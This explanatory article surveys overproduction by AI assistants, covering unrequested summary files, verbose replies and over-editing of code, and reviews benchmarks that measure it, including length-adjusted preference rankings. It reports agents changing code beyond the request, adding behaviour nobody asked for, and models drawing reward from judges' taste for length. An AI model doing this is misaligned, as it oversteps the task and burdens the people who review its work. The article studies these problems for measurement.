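# Overproduction by AI assistants and the use of archival appraisal to restrain it

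## What counts as overproduction by an AI assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft documents and change computer programs on request. Overproduction is output beyond what the task and its foreseeable later use require, whatever its length. Examples include an essay in reply to a yes-or-no question and a growing folder of reports that nobody opens.

Overproduction is easy to see in small programming jobs. In *Claude Haiku 4.5 auto create .md file for small enhance*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes a two-line code improvement that came with several new Markdown files (plain text with symbols marking headings and lists). *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?* lists what Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 added after one change: a quick overview, a file of implementation details, a set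 of flowcharts, a template reference and a deployment guide. The user had wanted a few bullet points in the chat and had to delete the files by hand. Rubanskyi (2025), in *Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 is creating a lot of unnecessary .md*, reports that code changes of around 20 lines in Atlassian's coding assistant, Rovo Dev, sometimes brought two or three new files of 60 lines or more, which nearly duplicated what the assistant had already printed on the screen. *Getting insane amount of .md files* reports about 2,000 lines of Markdown beside a few hundred lines of code. *How to stop AI agents from littering your codebase with Markdown files* (2025) describes the same behavior in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

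None of this shows how common the behavior is, since people who get no unrequested files don't post about it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted such files in controlled tests of four coding assistants running models from 2025. Depending on the assistant and model, they appeared in 0% to about 10% of runs when the task was to write code, and in 2.5% to 79% when it was to run or test an existing function. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of the forum complaints, had the 79% rate but left unrequested files in fewer than 5% of its code-writing runs. The files from the run-or-test tasks were test and drafting scripts, so the figures do not directly confirm the stories about summaries, but they do suggest that the rate depends heavily on the kind of task.

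In the forum thread *Claude 4.5 sonnet keeps writing long .md files*, one participant defends the files as a memory that carries a project's design from one session to the next, and reports going back to them weeks later. If so, the files were not overproduction for that user, even if an identical set would be for someone else. The definition includes foreseeable later use for this reason. Whether a file is overproduction does not depend on its format. Another participant in the thread forbade Markdown files and got the same reports as .txt files.

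An artifact is anything an assistant leaves behind that outlasts the exchange, such as a file, a test, a document or a stored note. Restraint is leaving out, or not creating, what is not needed while still completing the task. An assistant that writes no summary but also fails to fix the bug it was asked to fix is therefore not showing restraint.

### Models, tokens and agents

These assistants are built on large language models. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes such a model as a neural network that learns from huge text collections to predict what comes next. To write an answer, the model predicts one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text, and predicts the next from the longer text, repeating this until it stops. Every additional sentence therefore takes more computation.

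The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. The user's request, the conversation so far and any files the model has opened all count toward this limit. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a product's company or developer places before the user's messages, often where the user can't see them. Rubanskyi suspected that Rovo Dev's system prompt caused the extra files.

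An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or running commands. Its surplus output stays on the disk, whereas a chatbot's mostly scrolls out of view with the conversation.

### Four kinds of excess

The complaint that AI assistants write too much covers several things that can vary independently, one of which is the length of an answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures length against a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest reply that is correct, clear and meets the request. The minimal answer is one word for a question about the capital of Australia, and a short clarifying question for a message that says only "help". Borisov and colleagues revised or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimum, which points to a limit of the idea. A request to explain the causes of a war, for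 example, has no obvious shortest answer.

Added structure, such as headings, bullet lists, bold type and stock templates, is a separate form of overproduction. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' answers to legal research questions with reference answers by practicing attorneys. The attorneys' answers averaged 536 words, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged roughly 2,320. In the answers to their public sample of questions, Drozdov and colleagues found that most of the extra length was structure and exposition. Agents added section headers, worked through every element of a statute, including uncontested ones, and recited background that the question did not require, whereas the attorneys stated the holding and the authorities for it.

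Structure should be considered separately from length because a writer can add or remove it with hardly any change in length, and because readers may like it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 comparisons from a French site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and found that bold type, headers and lists are all associated with winning votes. Bold type has the largest association, but these features tend to occur together, and each estimate shrinks once the analysis includes the others. In a small experiment in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, and chose the Markdown version in 57% of their verdicts. Four of five AI models that judged the same pairs chose it more often than the people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. Sixty verdicts from two people are weak evidence, but the results fit the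 view that some formatting helps a reader and that AI judges tend to overrate it.

In programming, an assistant can also overproduce by over-editing, which means changing more of an existing program than the task requires. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fixes a three-line bug by rewriting fifty lines. An assistant can over-edit without adding anything new to the project, and its message to the user can still be short.

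The remaining category is new files and stored notes, which the forum complaints were about. It includes agent memory, the notes that an agent stores in one session and can read in later ones. These are harder to judge than an answer on a screen, because whether a note was worth writing depends on what happens afterwards, and someone has to decide how long to keep it.

### Why large output need not be excessive

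Size can be a misleading measure of overproduction. Goel and colleagues took patches (the sets of changes that agents submit) that had passed their tests, from 18 models, and compared them with what human developers had written for the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python coding tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. When Goel and colleagues counted only code, the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines, and on average the agents' code was about as necessary as the developers'. Of the edits they classed as extra, meaning changes to tests plus anything the task's tests did not need, 61% were tests and another 13% were documentation.

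The added tests were useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in the patched code, and the agents' tests caught 68% of them. The existing regression tests in the same files caught 46%, and the benchmark's own task tests caught 77%. A developer who asked for a one-line fix may still not want to maintain a new test file. The mix of extra edits also varies with the type of task. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that build new features, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

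In legal research, too, a rule that looked only at length and preferred short answers would have put the least accurate model first. Of the thirteen models that Drozdov and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini gave the shortest answers, at about 350 words, and had the lowest score. Longer answers went with higher accuracy across the models (a rank correlation of about 0.7), but they suspect that length here reflects a model's general ability and does not itself produce accuracy. GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words, and the attorneys' answers were shorter still.

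Even agents' working notes, the documents most likely to be waste, get read. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found that agents consulted plans, review logs and similar notes 382 times and created or edited them 367 times. These totals don't show whether each note was useful, because one plan opened twenty times would offset nineteen notes that were never opened.

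### Who bears the cost

Output that really is excessive usually burdens the reader first. Borisov and colleagues point to extra reading and scrolling, and cite research in which people preferred short explanations for simple matters. Longer output also costs more, since companies that sell access to models typically charge by the token, and a model's energy use rises roughly in line with the number of tokens it generates.

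When an assistant produces too much code, much of the burden falls on the reviewer, who checks changes before they join the shared program. Goel and colleagues summarize earlier research that found that larger changes take longer to review and that the size of a change predicts defects. A reviewer cannot safely skip code that looks superfluous, because they have to review it to know whether it is.

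The last party is the agent that later reads what an earlier one wrote. The clearest evidence concerns context files, which hold standing instructions for agents under names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Updates to these files mostly add lines and seldom remove any. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) explains that agents read the files when they start work and follow them closely. It cites a survey by Treude and Baltes that flagged possibly outdated code references in the instruction files of 23% of 356 software projects. In experiments where an instruction contradicted the code, agents followed the instruction.

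A leftover summary is not a context file, so an agent may never open it. But an agent that searches the project can find it, use part of its context window reading it, and assume it is current when it was accurate only on the day of the change. Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) use the term "Markdown Mayhem" for the wider problem, in which too many agents update too many Markdown files until neither people nor agents can tell which one is authoritative. Their position paper does not measure how often this happens.

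### How post-training shapes an assistant

Some of these habits may come from a product's system prompt, and others from the model's training. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce the errors. The resulting model can continue a text but is not reliably helpful. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it responds to people.

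Türkoğlu and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe the standard training procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to produce answers like them. The model then writes several answers to one request, and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting far from the version it started as. In practice, developers repeat the whole procedure with new data and new reward models.

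RLHF trains a language model toward the preferences of the people who rank its answers. About 40 people supplied the judgments for InstructGPT, an early and influential case that Türkoğlu describes. If such judges, or the reward model that learns from them, score longer answers higher than shorter ones of equal quality, this length bias rewards the language model for padding.

When a task has a checkable result, developers can use another kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program supplies the reward. For example, the agent writes code, the program runs tests on it, and the reward depends on whether they pass. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two publicly documented pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, that use supervised examples, then direct preference optimization (which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected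 answers without a separate reward model), and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference training for agent work.

If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, the agent gains nothing by leaving out the developer's five unwanted files. That would explain why the habit of adding such files persists through training but not where it came from, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen or weaken behavior the model already shows in some of its attempts.

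Archival appraisal is the archivist's decision about which records to keep, for how long and why. Archivists have long had to choose among more records than anyone can keep. Their criteria may help developers decide which artifacts an assistant should create and which it should later discard, though for now this is mostly a proposal.

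## Measuring whether answers are longer than needed

An evaluator needs a reference length to judge whether an answer is too long. YapBench, a benchmark released by Borisov and colleagues in January 2026, compares each answer's length with that of the minimal sufficient answer. It contains only requests for which a short reply is clearly enough, so the test is narrow but leaves little room to argue about the right length.

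### How YapBench works

The benchmark has 304 English prompts. Sixty are unclear messages, such as a row of dots or a bare "42", where the best response is a brief acknowledgment or a request to clarify. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one command or one line of code. For each prompt, the team wrote a reply and shortened it until any further cut would have made it wrong or unclear.

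The score for one prompt, called the YapScore, is the number of surplus characters:

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

Here L is the length of the model's reply and B is the length of the minimal answer. The team counts characters because models divide text into tokens differently, and it leaves out formatting symbols.

One item is a question about the freezing point of water in Celsius. The minimal answer is "0", which has one character. A reply that adds the Fahrenheit value and a note on pressure and impurities has 147 characters, so its YapScore is 147 − 1 = 146. Elsewhere Borisov and colleagues give the minimal answer as "0°C", which has three characters and would lower the score only to 144. A ratio would change much more, since the same reply is 147 times as long as "0" and 49 times as long as "0°C".

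A model's result in each category is its median YapScore, so a few very long replies have little effect. The overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of the three medians. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that is (283.5 + 130 + 441.5) / 3 = 285 extra characters, or roughly 50 words.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models, sending each prompt in a separate conversation without a system prompt. Half of the models had a YapIndex above about 274. The table lists scores for a selection of the models, in surplus characters.

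| Model | Unclear messages | Single facts | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

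GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, had the lowest score of the 76. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Scores differed more between categories. GPT-5 was nearly minimal on facts but wordy on unclear messages, while GPT-4o was brief on both but padded its code. Gemini 3 Flash answered the message "42" with a short essay about molybdenum, rainbows and baseball.

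The scores cover models available up to December 2025, so they include none of today's leading systems. The models also ran without a system prompt, whereas commercial assistants usually have one, sometimes with instructions about length.

YapBench does not check whether replies are correct, because the team considered the questions trivial for any modern assistant. An empty reply would therefore get a perfect score of zero. Errors in the unneeded part of a long reply also go unchecked. In one reply that the team prints, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, then wrongly added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger.

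### Whether extra length buys accuracy

The Pluto remark suggests that extra text gives a model more chances to be wrong. On a harder problem, though, the extra text may be the reasoning that leads to the answer, since each new token builds on the text before it.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks of school mathematics, reading comprehension, science and everyday reasoning. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. On 115 problems (7.7%), small models beat large ones by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Hakim suspected that the large models made mistakes because they elaborated too much, and gave these 115 problems to seven models with three kinds of prompt. The control prompt set no length limit. The brief prompt asked for fewer than 50 words in mathematics,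 ten words or fewer in reading comprehension, and a letter with one sentence of explanation in multiple choice. The direct prompt asked for only the answer.

With the brief prompt, the four large models' median reply fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The three small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to about 81%. The large models scored 61.7% with the direct prompt, so for them a little written reasoning was better than none. On two of the benchmarks, the large models overtook the small ones with the brief prompt, but those reversals are based on 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems.

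The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Hakim tested brevity only on problems that large models had already done badly on. Because the models always output their most likely next token, the control prompt would largely reproduce the original failures, while any new wording could lead to a correct answer. Hakim calls the narrowing of the gap between large and small models an upper bound for a different reason: the large models chosen for this test were especially prone to overelaborating.

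The prompts also differed in more than length. In multiple choice, only the brief prompt asked for a letter, and the scoring program marked a reply as wrong if it could not find a choice in it. Reading comprehension was the only benchmark whose control prompt specified the form of the answer (yes or no), and the only one where the gap did not shrink. Hakim argues that these questions need longer reasoning because the model has to combine several sentences of a passage, but the difference in prompts would explain the result equally well. Replies also stopped at 512 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions before they reached an answer.

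All five benchmarks score only a reply's final answer, which is a letter, a number, or a yes or no. An explanation can affect the score only by changing that answer, so the experiment can't show whether a reader would have found the explanation useful.

Other studies suggest that the kind of extra text matters. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compared 53 models on simple mathematics. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, generated about 18 times as many tokens as the others and were sometimes less accurate. But accuracy fell from 72% to 44% under a limit of 1,024 tokens. Unlike a request for brevity, a hard limit can stop a model halfway through its working.

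*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) separates padding from reasoning more directly, in small models that answer questions about images. DatologyAI's own model, trained on concise examples, used about 30 tokens per answer and got 69.1% right. A similar-sized competitor, Qwen3.5-4B, used 1,284 tokens and got 70.4%. General wordiness did not improve accuracy in any task group. Written-out reasoning beat the concise model in four of eight task groups at 2 billion parameters, but in only one at 4 billion. DatologyAI sells training-data curation, which the study recommends as the remedy, and the competing models differ from its own in more than answer length.

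The study also measures the computation a model uses per correct answer, estimated as 2 × parameters × average output tokens ÷ accuracy. This measure does not require a minimal answer, but it works only where answers can be marked right or wrong. Qwen3.5-4B used about 35 times as much computation per correct answer as the concise model, for a gain of 1.3 percentage points in accuracy.

### Hidden reasoning and the growth of output

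Reasoning models make it harder to tell whether answers are getting longer, because most of their output may be reasoning that the user never sees. The research group Epoch AI has published average output lengths on benchmark questions for models released up to April 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 591 tokens without its reasoning mode and 13,013 with it, and its score rose from 66% to 77%.

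Output also grew in models without a reasoning mode. The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 216 tokens, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averaged 797 on the same questions. The score rose from 31% to 67%, but too much else changed between the two models to attribute the gain to length. Two versions of GPT-4o, released six months apart in 2024, allow a closer comparison. The later one wrote 18% to 35% more on each of three benchmarks, and its scores stayed level or fell by a point.

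*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that average output grew about 2.2-fold a year for models without reasoning and about 5-fold a year for reasoning models. The estimate covers answers to benchmark questions up to spring 2025, when reasoning models wrote about eight times as much as the others. Replies in everyday chats may not have grown at the same pace.

Hidden reasoning can be excessive too. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that reasoning models use hundreds of tokens on questions such as what the capital of Australia is. If the answer is just "Canberra", the extra tokens add no reading time, but the user may wait longer and pay more. YapBench would score that reply zero because it doesn't count reasoning that a provider reports separately.

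More reasoning does not reliably make the visible reply longer. In YapBench, turning on reasoning raised the YapIndex of Qwen-Plus from 267 to 800, lowered that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 426 to 215, and barely changed that of Claude Opus 4.5. A single total for hidden and visible tokens therefore doesn't show how much the reader has to read.

### Adjusting preference scores for length

Many evaluations have no reference answer. Instead, a person or an AI judge picks the better of two replies. These judges tend to favor longer replies, so a developer can raise a model's score by making it wordier. AI judges may even prefer a long wrong answer to a short right one, as GPT-4 tended to do in an experiment by Chiang and Lee that Borisov and colleagues cite.

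Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' replies, ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression. This gives each model a strength, s, and treats the difference between two strengths as the log-odds that one model beats the other:

log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B are equally good, but A writes more, and voters' taste for length adds 0.3 to the log-odds. A then wins about 57% of the votes, and the regression credits A with greater strength. In August 2024 the site's operators at the time, LMSYS (2024), added style to the equation:

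log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B + w × (difference in style)

The style term covers the reply's length in tokens and how many headers, bold passages and lists it has, each with its own weight w. A model writes more than its opponent in some contests and less in others, so the regression can estimate the effect of length separately from the model's strength. In the example, the 0.3 would move from A's strength to the style term. Arena, as the site is now called, reported that the ranking changed once it controlled for length and formatting.

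AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, got a similar correction in 2024. Its length-controlled version estimates how often the model would win if length did not affect the judge's choice. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, this raised the agreement between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's votes were also biased by style, so closer agreement with them is only partial evidence that the correction worked.

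Arena was still adding models in October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, and other leaderboards have adopted similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a preference leaderboard from September 2025 that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

These corrections can also remove credit that a model deserves. Hu and colleagues, as summarized by Borisov and colleagues, argue that longer replies win mainly because they contain more information. If voters preferred a reply because it included a necessary warning, which also made it longer, a regression on length will attribute part of that preference to style. An adjusted score estimates only which model people would prefer if replies were equally long and similarly formatted. It doesn't identify the right length for a given request.

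### What a short reference answer misses

The right length also depends on who is asking. Asked in YapBench to name the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that scientists define deserts by low rain and snowfall, not by heat. YapBench counts that explanation as excess regardless of who is asking. Someone filling in a crossword doesn't need it, but someone who expected the Sahara may think the bare answer is a mistake and have to ask again.

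The same applies to the one-line commands. An experienced programmer wants only the command, while a beginner may need a sentence on what it does before running it. Borisov and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal standard for length. They plan to add a comparison set of tasks where detail helps, such as teaching and step-by-step instructions, so that the benchmark doesn't reward extremely short answers. Until they add it, a low YapIndex is evidence of brevity only on requests where brevity is clearly right.

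An evaluator could instead write separate reference answers for a beginner and an expert, and state in the prompt which of them is asking. Counting follow-up questions would also help, because an answer that is too short wastes the reader's time too, and YapBench doesn't measure that.

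## Measuring whether code changes are larger than needed

Excess is easier to check in code than in prose, because tests can show whether a program still works after someone removes part of a change. Researchers have measured over-editing in two main ways. Some plant a bug whose smallest fix they know and compare the model's fix with it. Others remove pieces of a finished change one at a time and rerun the tests. The results seem to conflict, since many models rewrite far more than a small planted bug requires, yet most of the code that agents write in full software projects is necessary.

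### Comparing a repair with a known minimal fix

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 Python functions, about ten lines long on average, that came with correct solutions and tests. They planted one or two small bugs in each, for example by changing "<" to "<=" or shifting a list index by one, and kept only functions that then failed their tests. The minimal fix is to undo the planted change, which means editing a single token in half of the tasks and never more than two lines.

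Each model received the task description and the broken function, and the prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function." The main measure is the excess edit distance:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here C is the corrupted function, G is the correct one and M is the model's version. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Comments and formatting don't count.

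As an invented example, suppose the corrupted function has 100 tokens and the minimal fix replaces one of them, so d(G, C) = 1/100 = 0.01. A model makes that fix and also inserts 50 tokens of input checks. Its version has 150 tokens and differs from the corrupted one by 51 edits, so d(M, C) = 51/150 = 0.34, and the excess is 0.34 − 0.01 = 0.33.

Zhu and colleagues calculated the excess only for repairs that passed the tests. It averaged 0.195 across 50 model settings, which included many models both with and without extended reasoning. The table gives results for some of the models without extended reasoning. Added complexity is how much higher the repair scores than the correct function on a standard measure of branches and nesting.

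| Model | Repairs that passed | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 73.8% | 0.397 | 2.88 |

In this table, the models that rewrote the most also fixed the fewest bugs, so there is no sign that the extra editing made repairs more reliable. Extended reasoning changed little for some models, with GPT-5.5's excess still at 0.299 and Claude Opus 4.7's rising slightly to 0.075.

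In one task, Zhu and colleagues gave a function with an off-by-one error to 20 models, five times each. Correcting a single line was enough to pass all five of the function's tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. The tests required none of this. Among the models whose repairs all passed, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, with GPT-5.4 at the top.

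To see what large rewrites consist of, the team had GPT-5.5 categorize 530 passing repairs from five models, each with an excess of at least 0.5. A repair could fall into more than one category. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again by a different route instead of patching the existing code. About 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects, which can break other code that relies on them, and about 24% added features such as extra plotting.

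Zhu and colleagues also checked the measure against human judgment. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model had written them. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with less excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. In a separate check, one annotator examined 100 repairs with high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79. Another 17 were valid alternative fixes, and four were unclear. A high score therefore usually indicates over-editing, but comparing repairs with a single reference fix sometimes counts a legitimate alternative as excess.

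*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai et al., 2026) also plants bugs, but it counts lines instead of tokens. Precision is the share of the model's edited lines that the repair needed, and recall is the share of the bugs that the model fixed. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both while editing ten lines, its recall is 2/2 = 100% and its precision is 2/10 = 20%. A fix for a one-line bug can use up to three lines without penalty if it does not work without them.

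On 5,751 programs with one to four such bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often (76.1% and 75.7%), but precision was 39.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt asked for minimal edits, so these results don't show the models' default behavior. When Chai and colleagues dropped that request in a smaller experiment, the precision of GPT-5.1-Codex fell below 20%. However, they had excluded 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly, so the reported precision of every model is lower than it was on the full set.

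Newer models did better, but the gap between them remained. On 484 programs with longer bugs, some from real software projects, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 77.8% precision. GPT-5.5 reached 60.9%, although it passed the tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% against 75.8%). Letting a model run the tests and try again did not help much. On a sample of the single-line bugs, the most precise agent that could do this, Claude Code, reached about 50%.

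### Comparing patches with what developers wrote

Nobody knows the smallest possible fix for most real programming tasks, so researchers often use the developer's patch as the reference. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' patches with those from 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of November 2025, using only system patches that solved their tasks. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did. The median system changed 122% more lines, edited 13% more files, and added 44% more cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program.

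The systems changed more lines than the developers did, ranging from 18% more for Agentless to over 15,000% more for a system from the company Z.ai. Tests and scripts for reproducing bugs account for much of the excess at the upper end. Z.ai's patches included such files in 320 of the 341 tasks it solved, while the median system's patches included them in seven. These files don't explain the whole difference, because Trae and Lingxi included none and still changed 98% and 82% more lines than the developers.

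Luo and colleagues calculate a ratio for each task and then take the mean, which gives a lot of weight to tasks with tiny fixes. If a developer changes one line in one task and 100 in another, and an agent changes five and 90, the agent's ratios are 5 and 0.9. The mean is 2.95, so the agent's patches look almost three times as large, even though it changed 95 lines in total and the developer changed 101.

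Systems that revise their patches repeatedly produced patches 406% larger than the developers', compared with 96% larger for the other systems. The systems that solved the most tasks also produced larger patches. Luo and colleagues conclude that designs that make agents more capable also inflate their patches. However, the systems differ in many other ways, including the underlying model, so this comparison cannot establish the cause.

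### Removing each piece and rerunning the tests

The extra code in a larger patch may be code that the task needs. Goel and colleagues tested for this directly in 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, all using GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of these runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE.

For each run, they replayed the agent's recorded edits to find out which step had written each line. They then split the final patch into pieces. A piece is a block of neighboring changed lines, and a new file counts as one piece. Next, they undid one piece, left the others in place and reran the task's tests. If a test failed, the piece was needed. They repeated this for every piece and calculated the score for code as:

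code necessity = needed code pieces ÷ all code pieces

Suppose a patch has eight code pieces. Undoing any one of seven makes a test fail, but undoing the eighth, which handles empty input, does not. The patch's code necessity is 7/8 = 0.875, so 12.5% of its pieces count as unneeded.

The method removes pieces one at a time, so it miscounts pieces that duplicate each other. If two of the eight pieces perform the same essential check, the patch still works when either one is undone. Both then count as unneeded, although the patch has to keep one of them. A patch with a single code piece always scores 1, since undoing that piece brings back the original bug.

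On SWE-bench Verified, the mean code necessity was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven models scored significantly higher than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three scored lower. One-piece patches raise both averages, because they make up over half of the agents' patches and half of the developers'. Among patches with at least two code pieces, agents averaged about 0.75 and developers 0.73, so roughly a quarter of the code in these patches was unneeded by this test.

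Outside test files, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developers. With test files included, the ratio is 2.33, which seems to conflict with these scores. But that ratio compares the models' code and tests with the developers' code alone, because the benchmark stores the developers' tests separately.

The breakdown of the extra edits, 61% tests and 13% documentation, should also be read with caution. The benchmark restores its own test files before grading, so removing an agent's test usually can't change the result. Goel and colleagues therefore count almost every test edit as extra, even if a developer would have wanted it.

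### How the result depends on what counts as needed

The eighth piece in the example handled empty input, which users might well enter even if no test covers it. To catch such cases, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code. They ran the scripts on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the piece, and on the developer's version.

Of the 3,559 agent pieces checked this way, all of which had looked unneeded in the tests, 89% changed the program's behavior and 11% made no detectable difference. For 36% of all the pieces, the developer's version behaved like the full patch, so the agent had handled a case that the developer also handled but the tests missed. For 45%, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the piece, which suggests that the agent had made a change nobody asked for. For the rest, the results were mixed or the developer's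 version matched neither version of the patch.

Under the stricter check, an untested piece counts as needed only if it makes the program behave like the developer's version. Some pieces from both groups then count as needed, but many more of these are the developers' pieces.

| A piece counts as needed if removing it… | Agents | Developers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes the task's tests fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
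| makes the tests fail or moves behavior away from the developer's version | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| makes the tests fail or changes behavior in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

The middle row favors developers by design. A developer's piece that changes behavior always matches the developer's own version, so it counts as needed, while an agent's piece has to match the developer's choices. The last row favors agents because it accepts changes that nobody requested. The data therefore do not show whether agents or developers write more unneeded code, but they do show that the difference is only a few percentage points, much smaller than the raw line counts suggest.

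On DeepSWE, where tasks involve building new features, the mean code necessity was 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. About a fifth of the code therefore appears unneeded, but some of it may do useful things that the tests miss, because Goel and colleagues did not apply the stricter check to this benchmark.

### What the added tests are worth

In Goel and colleagues' experiment with small planted bugs, agents' new or strengthened tests caught 102 (23%) of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests had missed. The added tests caught 73% of the bugs planted in needed code, compared with 31% of those in unneeded code.

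About half of the patches with test edits contained only tests the agent wrote after its last necessary change to the code. The run showed a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards in just 9% of the patches with test edits. An agent that writes a test for finished code may only record what the code already does, including its mistakes. The planted bugs can't reveal this problem because they measure whether a test detects later changes, not whether the original behavior was right.

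### Where the unneeded code comes from

Goel and colleagues found that, in patches that solve their tasks, little of the unneeded code is left over from debugging, such as a temporary print statement that the agent forgot to delete. On SWE-bench Verified, 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code pieces (4%) came from steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded pieces as part of the fix and another 11% while revising it. The debugging share was about the same on DeepSWE.

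The method may undercount leftover debugging code because it attributes each piece of code to the last step that changed it. If an agent adds a debugging check and later reworks it, the check counts as part of the fix. GPT-6.1 Sol assigned most of the step labels, and no person checked them, though a second model agreed with 84% of the labels in a large sample. Even so, the debugging share is so small that deleting leftovers would remove little of the excess.

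The amount of unneeded code varies between models. The table shows six of the 18.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: tasks solved | Code necessity | DeepSWE: tasks solved | Code necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 67.3% | 0.790 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 0.912 | 49.6% | 0.866 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 67.3% | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
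| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 41.6% | 0.814 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 21.2% | 0.798 |

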